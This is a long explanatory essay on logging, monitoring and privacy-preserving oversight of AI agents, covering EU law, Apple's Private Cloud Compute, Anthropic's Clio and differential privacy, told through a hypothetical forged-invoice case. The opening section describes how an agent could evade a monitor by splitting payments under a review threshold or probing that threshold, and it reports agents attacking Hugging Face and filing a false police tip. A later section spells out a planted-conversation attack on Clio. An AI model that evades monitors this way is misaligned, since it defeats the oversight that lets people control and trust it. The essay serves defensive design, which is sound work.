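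The agent doesn't need the monitor's instructions, the thresholds for alerts, the schedule of random checks or the alerts about itself. If it knows that the company reviews every payment above £5,000, for example, it can split the £8,240 for invoice 4471 into two payments of £4,120. It also shouldn't be able to change its stored logs or switch off the monitor, whether or not it knows how they work.

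Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection, because an agent can work it out from the monitor's responses. If the threshold is a whole number of pounds up to £16,384, an agent can find it in 14 attempts by halving the range each time. The company could investigate any agent that triggers several reviews in a row. But if 14 agents shared a message board, each could make one attempt without looking suspicious on its own.

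Secrecy can also make agents curious. The ExploitGym agents didn't know how the scorer worked, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out. Telling them that nobody checked how they got their flags would have removed that motive, but they could then have cheated immediately. Whatever OpenAI told the agents, it needed to keep them away from the scorer and from one another.

Information for outside readers can also reach agents. An appendix in the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring, including important limitations. People need such details to judge whether the monitoring works, but future models may read them, just as the agents in July read the paper about their test. A company can publish the general design and test results while keeping current thresholds and schedules private. It can change a threshold quickly if an agent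 discovers it. If the monitoring doesn't cover a certain kind of action, the company has to close that gap, because it can't count on every agent failing to find it.

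## The European Union's logging duty and data protection

So far, the furniture maker has decided for itself what its agent logs, but companies in the European Union will soon have less choice. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, requires some AI systems to keep automatic logs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits what a company may record about people and how long it may keep the record.

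### What the AI Act requires

The logging duty covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It falls on the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. For the invoice agent, the vendor is the provider and the furniture maker is the deployer.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor its daily operation.

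aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains that one log can serve all three purposes. The furniture maker could use the log to find the email that led to a wrong payment, or to hold back a suspicious payment. The vendor could use it to notice that payments to new accounts had doubled since the last update.

Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to work out what to record from the three purposes of logging.

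Providers must keep the logs for a period of at least six months that suits the system's purpose, according to the text in activemind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. Both articles apply only to logs under the party's control, and both allow for exceptions in other laws, particularly data protection law. If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the furniture maker may not control any logs. Flux Point Studios, a software company, warns against relying on the vendor alone, because a system often outlasts the customer's contract.

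A national authority can demand the logs from a provider through a reasoned request under Article 21. The European Commission's *Article 26* also lists cooperation with authorities among deployers' duties.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, strengthens the powers of the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to retain data. It supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If the furniture maker bought its agent from such a provider, the AI Office would supervise the provider, and a national authority would supervise the furniture maker. The AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, whereas the American court's order gave ChatGPT users' conversations to OpenAI's opponents.

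### Later dates and an unfinished standard

The July amendment postponed the start of the logging rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The furniture maker could therefore buy an agent in 2027 and use it for years without the logging duty applying. But vendors update agents often, and it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant design change.

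In May 2026, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. For now, companies have to interpret Article 12 for themselves.

It may not be clear which systems are high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on classifying them were still a draft in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses. Paying invoices is not among them, but an agent that also evaluated the staff who approve payments could count as high-risk.

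### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR protects people, not companies. Okafor's name, the time of each approval, and the name and email address of Northfield's accountant are all personal data. Northfield's bank account number is personal data if the business belongs to a sole trader, but not if it is a limited company.

| GDPR rule | What it requires | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for stated purposes and don't reuse it for incompatible ones | Approval times collected to check the agent should not become a ranking of staff by speed |
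| Data minimisation | Collect only what the purpose needs | Log the result of the account check, not the whole email |
| Storage limitation | Keep personal data no longer than the purpose needs | Have a reason for each extra month |
| Access | Give people a copy of their data on request, normally within a month | Okafor can ask for the entries about Okafor's approvals |
| Erasure | Delete data on request in certain cases, unless an exception applies | An exception covers data that the law requires the company to keep |

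The AI Act leaves these rules in force. It also helps companies comply with one of them. The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and a legal obligation is one. A company can therefore rely on the logging duty for the entries the duty requires, but not for everything its software can record.

Readers of the Act differ on how its six-month minimum fits with the GDPR. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, tells deployers to keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the GDPR requires it. But the Act's wording, "unless provided otherwise", could also permit a shorter period, and the GDPR is more often a reason to delete data than to keep it. Since the GDPR sets no fixed period for logs, the safer reading is that the six-month minimum applies to the log entries Article 12 requires, and the GDPR determines how much personal data they contain.

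Pseudonyms cause another disagreement. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no means of identifying the people concerned. A log with supplier codes could therefore be personal data for the furniture maker, which has the key, but not for the vendor. Lawyers can disagree about how easily the vendor could identify someone from the remaining details.

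### Invoice 4471 under both laws

Suppose the furniture maker is in Ireland and pays Northfield, a British supplier, in pounds. Its agent counts as high-risk, the vendor released the current version after the rules took effect, and the agent pays invoice 4471 on 12 January 2028. Neither law prescribes the fields, but this design would be reasonable:

| Field | Form in the log | Main purpose under Article 12 | Usual readers |
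|---|---|---|---|
| Time, agent version and payment reference | In full | Monitoring after release | Finance staff and vendor |
| Account check | "Matches supplier file: no" | Recognising risk | Finance staff and vendor |
| Payee and account | A code for the supplier; the number stays in the accounting system | Monitoring daily operation | Finance staff |
| Source of the new account | "Incoming email", with a reference to the message | Recognising risk | Finance staff |
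| Approval | The approver, the question shown and the company rule that allowed it | Monitoring daily operation | Finance manager |

The vendor can find the fault without learning the supplier's name or who approved the payment. An investigator can follow the references to the email and the account number, and an authority could ask for any of this information.

The company must keep the entry until at least 12 July 2028. After that, it needs its own reason for holding the personal data. In the earlier invented figures, it discovered 97 of every 100 bad payments within a year, which would be a good reason to keep the log for a year but a poor one to keep it for five. Irish tax law generally requires businesses to keep records for six years, but that rule covers the invoice and the payment, not everything the agent logged about them.

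On 1 March, Northfield asks the furniture maker to erase its data. If Northfield is a limited company, it has no right to erasure under the GDPR, though its contract might give it one. If it is a sole trader, or if the request comes from the accountant whose name is in the email, the furniture maker has to reply within a month.

The furniture maker can refuse to delete the required log entry because the six months have not passed, and the invoice because of the tax rules. If the parties are already arguing about the missing £8,240, it can also keep whatever it needs to defend a legal claim. None of these reasons justifies keeping a copy of the email passage in which Northfield's owner mentioned medical bills. Health data has extra protection under the GDPR, and none of the log's three purposes requires this detail. The furniture maker should delete the passage, for instance by destroying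 its encryption key, and normally has to tell anyone it shared the passage with, such as the vendor, about the deletion.

### Whether a reasoning trace counts as a log

Article 12 refers to events and does not mention reasoning traces. The EU adopted it three months before OpenAI introduced o1, so its drafters had little reason to consider such traces.

There is a good argument that a trace is a log. The software produces it automatically, and for invoice 4471 it was the only record that contained both the mismatch and the agent's reason for ignoring it. Recognising such situations is one of the purposes of logging under Article 12. The arguments against are that a trace may misdescribe what happened, and that the Act's only list of required fields, which is for biometric systems, contains facts about each use and no explanations. Courts have not had to decide the question because the duty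 does not apply yet.

The answer affects how long the furniture maker should keep its traces. Deleting them after 90 days, as suggested earlier, would be too soon if they are logs. If they aren't, the company needs its own reason to keep the personal data in them for six months. At 200 runs a day, it would hold about 36,500 traces over six months, compared with 18,000 over 90 days. A cautious company could copy the important events from each trace into the log, filter out personal data and keep the filtered trace for six months.

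A company that receives only encrypted traces can store or delete them but not read them, so it is debatable whether they are under its control. The model developer can read them, but it isn't the provider of the invoice agent unless it also sells the agent. The amended Act requires the vendor and the model developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The vendor could ask for that agreement to include access to traces after an incident, but the Act doesn't specifically entitle it to them.

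### Whether the log must be tamper-evident

Article 12 contains no requirement on tampering, although VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, describes the record-keeping requirements as strict. Two other rules help a little. The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand manipulation by outsiders, and the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data against unauthorised changes. But access controls and backups might satisfy both rules, and neither clearly requires a hash chain or a copy outside the company's control that would expose the company's own deletions.

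Law firms often recommend tamper-evident logs anyway. This is sensible because an authority investigating a disputed payment would otherwise depend on records from the party with the strongest motive to change them. The AI Office can fine a company for supplying false information, but only if it discovers that the information is false.

### Who authorised the payment

A log can be complete and unaltered without showing that anyone had the authority to approve what the agent did. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents to find out how often developers explain this. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

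| Feature | Documents that clearly described it, of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 |
| A checkpoint before an important action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 |

Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about contestable AI in general, not agents. Many others mentioned these safeguards without enough detail. For example, 40 partly described a checkpoint, often by mentioning human review without specifying when it took place.

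One researcher did most of the classification, and the systems may have controls that their developers never described publicly. The figures therefore don't show how common the safeguards are. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were unusually detailed about how agents run, so a random selection would probably have shown even less.

They conclude that traces serve debugging better than accountability. A developer can learn from a tool history that an agent sent a message, but perhaps not which request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. Similarly, the line "confirmation: m.okafor, chat window" in the original log of invoice 4471 doesn't show whether Okafor was allowed to accept a new bank account.

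The AI Act doesn't clearly close this gap. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove a deployer has done this. The association looks for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the event that triggers a review and a route for escalation. The furniture maker could have all of this in a policy document and keep a log that satisfies Article 12, yet be unable to connect the policy to the log for a particular payment. Only the biometric rules explicitly require the log to identify the people who verified a result. The "Approval" row in the design above would make the connection, but the company chooses whether to include it.

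### What the affected person can obtain

The Act gives access to logs mainly to companies and authorities. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the national authority, which can obtain them from the provider or deployer. A person significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role, but this right does not include a copy of the log.

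The GDPR's right of access goes further for personal data. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who was also its employee and wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data, was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not normally to the names of staff who had acted on the bank's instructions. Northfield's accountant could probably find out when the furniture maker consulted the accountant's details, but not that Okafor had done so. Northfield, which is waiting for the £8,240, has no right of access at all if it is a limited company.

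Shi and DiFranzo suggest producing different views of one record for different readers, all linked by the same reference. An affected outsider might need only the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. For invoice 4471, Northfield could receive this notice:

> We paid invoice 4471 on 12 January to the account ending 7718. Our finance team approved the change of account. If this is wrong, call us on the number in your contract.

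The notice would reveal almost nothing that Northfield shouldn't know, and Northfield would see at once that the account wasn't its own. The furniture maker would have to send the notice to the address already in the supplier file, because a reply to the forged email would go to the fraudster, who would confirm the account.

### Accountability without surveillance

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI whose conduct people can't scrutinise undermines accountability, and that developers should not trade accountability for capability. It opens with the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. The Hugging Face case supports the argument, because investigators relied on the traces to work out the agents' motives. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the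 potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task, so the argument is strongest for agents that handle money or critical infrastructure.

The main objection to detailed logs is that they also record people. Shi and DiFranzo warn that workers' actions, private records and passwords may reach developers and auditors who don't need them. Jenkins and colleagues add that others with access to the data may use it for new purposes.

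If the log records when each question appeared and when Okafor answered, the furniture maker can see that Okafor approves most payments within two seconds, which is valuable evidence that the human check is not working. The same log gives a manager a minute-by-minute record of Okafor's day, including every break. Article 26, as reproduced by activemind.legal, requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the logging provisions don't give those workers a veto.

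Making the agent harder to scrutinise would do little to protect Okafor. If its reasoning became unreadable, the company would lose the explanation for the payment to account 61847718 but would still have every one of Okafor's clicks. Private data in traces is a real problem, but a company can reduce it by filtering the traces and restricting who reads them. O'Keefe and Winter's demand for AI that people can scrutinise is therefore compatible with strict limits on records about workers.

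Jenkins and colleagues propose judging a logging system by whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal data. The finance manager is entitled to know whether staff approve payments carefully, and a weekly figure for the whole team would show this. An investigator may need to know who approved one disputed payment, so the log could hold a staff code that only the investigator can match to a name. But if Okafor is the only person at the furniture maker who approves payments, the weekly figure describes Okafor alone, and the code doesn't conceal who approved a payment.

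## Oversight without reading individual records: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Anthropic's Clio

A manager can use a weekly figure for a whole finance team to check whether staff approve payments carefully, without seeing anyone's individual clicks. In 2024, two companies announced much larger systems that restrict overseers in a similar way. Apple's Private Cloud Compute answers AI requests on servers that keep no record of them, and Apple's staff see only a fixed set of measurements. Anthropic's Clio uses a model to summarise conversations and shows analysts only descriptions of large groups of them.

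### Servers without a general log

iPhones and Macs handle simple AI tasks themselves and send harder ones to Apple's servers. The model on the server has to read a request in order to answer it, so encrypting the request on its way there isn't enough. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how ordinary cloud services leak data from this point. An engineer who is troubleshooting may record thousands of users' requests by accident. Many services also have "break-glass" access, special permissions for emergencies, which is very hard to limit while someone is using it.

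Apple therefore built its servers without the usual remote login, debugging mode and general-purpose logging. A general-purpose logging tool stores whatever text a programmer passes to it, so Apple allows only logs and measurements that it has specified and reviewed in advance to leave the machine. The server deletes each request after answering it, and every restart destroys the encryption keys for anything left on the disk.

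A zero-retention contract promises something similar, but the customer has to take the provider's word for it. Apple's devices check the server before they send any data:

1. Apple enters a measurement of each software release, in effect a hash, in a public log that works much like the certificate logs described earlier.
2. When a server starts, its security chip measures the software and vouches for the result with a key that Apple certified after inspecting the hardware.
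3. The user's device checks the certificate and looks for the measurement in the public log.
4. If both are in order, the device encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it.

The request travels through a relay run by another company, so Apple's server can read the request without seeing the user's internet address. The relay sees the address but can't read the request.

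Private Cloud Compute is a form of confidential computing, in which hardware shields data from the people who operate the machine and can prove which software is running. Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute, both announced in 2025, are comparable services. In 2026, Apple extended its system to Google's data centres, partly to handle agents that use tools. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the extension uses chips from NVIDIA, Intel and Google, and the most sensitive components need proofs from at least two independent vendors. Apple was still phasing in some protections that summer.

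### What outsiders can verify

Researchers can download the server software and run it in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple has also published the source code of some components. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists among them the program that filters outgoing logs, so outsiders can look for measurements that reveal too much. SecurityWeek reported that Apple offers $50,000 to $1 million for finding serious flaws. Apple (2026) has issued a report in a standard audit format on its controls over setting up the servers.

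Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a software release after logging it, so a device may send data to software that no outsider has examined. Apple can't later deny having used that software, though.

The most thorough independent test comes from Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, and they saw no sign that earlier requests influenced later answers. But outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source code and get identical files, so it is hard to confirm that the programs match the published code. In one case they didn't match. The published code checks the signature on a token that shows a device may use the service, but the live servers accepted a token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros. Tokens meant for a single use worked between two and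 five times.

These faults mainly affect who can use the service. Another finding affects privacy more directly, because a value stored with each single-use token could link requests from the same device. Only the server handling a request receives everything needed to make the link.

If the hardware works as claimed, the device's check proves which software a server is running. It can't prove that the software has no mistakes, and it doesn't show what people do with the model. Someone could spend all day asking the model to write forged invoices, and Apple would have no text to review. Apple sends a longer-lived token with each request so that it could block abusers in future, but Dittmar and colleagues report that it hasn't built this blocking yet. They did run into limits on volume. Each of these tokens allowed about 1,000 requests a day, and a further check sometimes disabled tokens for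 a month or two. Such limits would hinder a company trying to copy the model, but they wouldn't prevent someone from asking a single dangerous question.

An operator could run a safety filter on the server and release only a count of refused requests. If the operator published the filter along with the other software, the public could see exactly what the filter reports, but an attacker could also run the filter on their own computer and reword a request until it passed.

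### How Clio turns conversations into groups

Clio keeps far more information than Apple's servers do, but removes detail before an analyst sees it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The right-hand column shows what would hypothetically happen to the run that paid invoice 4471.

| Step | What Clio does | Invoice 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A small model answers a set question about each conversation and leaves out private details | "Check a supplier's invoice and pay it" |
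| Grouping | Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar ones | Joins other invoice payments |
| Size check | Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts | The group is large enough |
| Description | A larger model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and short description | "Process and pay supplier invoices" |
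| Privacy audit | Another model removes descriptions that contain private information | The description passes |
| Hierarchy | A model arranges the groups under broader headings | "Automate bookkeeping" |

To measure Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, and 84% of a similar set about harmful topics. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% accurate. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to repeat it often.

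The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of them contained information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A model made these judgments, and it had been right 98% of the time on a test set with invented private details.

The accuracy figures came from questions about a conversation's topic, and Anthropic has since warned against applying them too widely. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that nobody had validated questions about the model's behaviour in the same way. An agent's overseer would mostly ask about behaviour.

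### One forged invoice and three thousand

Suppose a provider handles a million agent runs a day, and Clio analyzes a random 100,000 of them. The run that paid invoice 4471 has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the sample. If it is, it might join a group of 5,000 ordinary payments, and the model that describes the group might read 50 of the group's summaries. The chance that the model reads the summary of the bad payment is then 1 in 1,000. Even if it does, its task is to describe what the conversations have in common, so it may not mention that payment.

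Now suppose the fraudster sends the same change-of-bank notice to 3,000 companies whose agents use this provider. About 300 of those runs will be in the sample. If their summaries mention the new bank details, they may form a group that an analyst will see is new since last week. Each run looks like a plausible payment, but the number of them is suspicious.

Tamkin and colleagues report real cases of this kind. In one, Clio found a large group of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

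Whether the campaign shows up also depends on the question Clio is used to answer. If the question is only what task the user wanted done, all 300 summaries may read "pay an invoice", and the campaign will be indistinguishable from the rest of the larger group. A better question would be whether the agent used bank details that differed from the stored ones. The answer is a comparison fact, like the ones in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, counted across all customers.

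A badly worded question can also lead Claude to report problems that don't exist. Anthropic found that if Claude is required to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one, however small. A correct answer without caveats may end up in a group labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic advises including an option such as "nothing notable" and using fixed categories to estimate how common something is.

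When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it switches off the size check and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. The reassuring results of the 2024 privacy test therefore don't apply to these investigations.

### Planted conversations

In 2026, Anthropic began letting outsiders use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only group descriptions and counts. This protected users but made errors hard to catch, because nobody could compare a category with the conversations in it. The teams tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on conversations with Claude.

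Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify someone from the results, but they couldn't. They did link one group to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

The audit assumed an attacker who only reads what Anthropic publishes. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested one who also adds conversations. They ran their own copy of Clio on public chats, mixed with invented ones in which people described an illness. If the minimum group size is 50 and the attacker knows the target's age, sex and one symptom, the attack works like this:

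1. The attacker writes 49 conversations that mention the same age, sex and symptom, so that Clio is likely to group them with the target's.
2. The target's conversation brings the group to 50, just enough to pass the size check.
3. The planted conversations contain instructions that tell the describing model to include the target's disease.
4. The attacker reads the disease in the published description.

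When Claude models ran Clio on data that included 1,000 other chats, a cautious version of the attack named a disease for 17 of 100 targets, all correctly. With 100,000 other chats, it worked on only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Across four families of models, the attack extracted a disease from 163 group descriptions, and the model doing the privacy audit flagged none of them.

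Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because the attacker doesn't know when a study will take place and people review the results before release. Random sampling makes the attack harder still. If a study samples one conversation in 100, the attacker has to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample. That may be feasible, since Anthropic has accused MiniMax of running 13 million exchanges through false accounts. But however many conversations the attacker plants, the target's own conversation would be missing from the sample 99% of the time. The attack is more worrying for a provider that analyses every conversation.

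For the invoice agent, an attacker wouldn't need an account with the provider, because anyone who can send the furniture maker an invoice can put text into a run that the summarising model will read.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have similar tools for reporting how people use their assistants. OpenAI's tool sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, which leaves less room for planted instructions to affect the results. Annamalai and colleagues argue that all three tools are vulnerable in principle, but didn't attack any of them.

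### Differential privacy and the lone event

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a Clio-like system at Google with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It limits how much any one conversation can change a report:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the method that produces the report, x and x′ are two collections that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible reports. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including your conversation can make any report at most about 2.72 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

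Urania does this by adding random noise when it forms the groups and counts their members. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description sees only the most common keywords, so an instruction planted in a conversation never reaches that model.

The noise removes a lot of detail. Urania's reports covered 72% of the topics that a version without the guarantee found at the weakest privacy setting, and only 8% at the strongest. Even the strongest setting isn't very strict, because its separate ε values add up to about 5, which allows a report to be up to 148 times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it.

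Still, the guarantee helped against planted conversations. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε = 25, using Claude models, only 48% of the diseases they extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. The guarantee covers single conversations, so it gives weaker protection to someone who has hundreds of them. This would apply to the furniture maker's agent, which runs 200 times a day.

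Differential privacy can also be used to prove that a private report can't reliably reveal a single bad payment. Suppose a report with ε = 1 and a negligible δ includes an alarm for forged invoices, and the alarm sounds 90% of the time when the data contains one bad run. It stays silent the other 10% of the time. Under the privacy guarantee, removing the bad run can make silence at most 2.72 times as likely, or about 27%. The alarm must therefore sound in at least about 73% of reports on data with no bad runs. With 100 bad runs, the permitted ratio grows to 2.72 to the 100th power, so the alarm can be almost perfectly accurate. A provider that promises this much privacy for each conversation can still look for campaigns, but needs another way to catch a lone fraud.

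Google has since used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to requests to create and edit images. Google's staff have especially limited permission to read these requests. *SHIP* (2026) compares a newer differentially private method with five earlier ones, including Urania.

### Which failures of the invoice agent each design would reveal

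In the table, a hypothetical provider either runs the furniture maker's agent on servers like Apple's or analyses the agent's runs with a tool like Clio. The first isn't possible today, because Apple offers no interface for other companies' software. The second is closer to current practice, because Anthropic has run Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, although it left business customers out of the results in its 2024 paper and out of the 2026 pilot.

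| Failure | Servers like Apple's | A tool like Clio |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays one forged invoice | Missed | Almost certainly missed |
| A fraudster sends the same notice to 3,000 companies | Missed | Visible if the question covers bank details |
| The agent repeats a failed call all night | Visible in traffic or error counts, if the operator chose to measure them | Visible if analysts count the steps in each run |
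| A model update makes agents accept new accounts twice as often | Missed | Visible if analysts ask the same question before and after |
| The agent leaves its real reason out of its trace | Missed | Missed, because the summary relies on what the agent wrote |
| The provider starts recording invoices | The customer's device won't send data to unlisted software, and outsiders can inspect listed software | Missed |

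The first row matters most to the furniture maker, and neither design helps with it. Both designs restrict only what the provider sees, so the furniture maker can still keep its own log of what it sent and received, compare each account number with the supplier file, and hold back a payment that doesn't match. The greater risk is that a small customer will assume the provider is watching for such mistakes, when the provider has deliberately designed its system so that it can't.

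### Unlocking one record

Graduated access is a compromise between reading every record and reading none. An automated monitor examines every run, but people normally see only totals. When the monitor flags a run, an investigator can ask to open its record, and a second person has to approve the request. The system then decrypts the record and logs who opened it and why.

Encryption can enforce the second approval. The system gives each record its own key and splits the key into two random-looking parts that are useless alone. The investigator's system holds one part and the approver's holds the other. Neither person can open a record alone, but together they could still open one secretly.

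In Anthropic's safety work with Clio, an analyst who finds a suspicious group of conversations can refer it to a few designated staff, who may read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic doesn't automatically punish anyone on the basis of a group. Apple, by contrast, built no emergency access into Private Cloud Compute, because any mechanism for opening records could be misused. Its servers don't keep a user's data after answering a request.

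The approver's review is only meaningful if there aren't too many cases. In the earlier example of a service with a million runs a day, the monitor raised about 10,000 alarms, nearly all of them false. Anyone who had to approve that many would soon be approving them as fast as Okafor did. A second automated check cut the number to about 180. If the investigator and the approver each spend five minutes on every alarm, the work takes 30 hours a day, or about four people's time.

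The approver also needs a reason to say no. A message such as "The account differs from the supplier file, and the new number came from an email" lets them decide whether to open the record, without showing them the supplier's name or the amount. A message with only "risk score 0.93" gives them no facts to judge.

Someone who can change the rules for raising alarms can use them to get access to records. An employee who wants to read the furniture maker's files could add a rule that flags every payment to a timber company, and the approver would see a series of properly raised alarms. Changes to the rules should therefore need a second person's approval too, and the log should record them.

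Someone also has to check whether the alarm works. Opening random records that it passed would be slow and intrusive, because so few of them are fraudulent. The provider could instead send its own forged invoices through the system and count how many the alarm catches. This exposes no customer, but it tests only the kinds of fraud someone has thought of.

Group results can help reveal a classifier's errors. In 2024, Anthropic had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each Clio group with how often its safety classifiers had flagged that group. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, Anthropic found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A provider could run the same comparison on payment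 alarms without unlocking any customer's record. The comparison would still miss anything both models miss and any failure too rare to affect a group's average.

For those failures, the best evidence may come from the people who lost money. When Northfield phones to ask about its £8,240, the provider learns of a bad run independently of its own monitor. It can then check whether the monitor raised an alarm and, if so, who declined to open the record. To do this, the provider needs to keep the monitor's result for every run for at least as long as suppliers usually take to complain. Someone outside the team that runs the monitor should do the checking.
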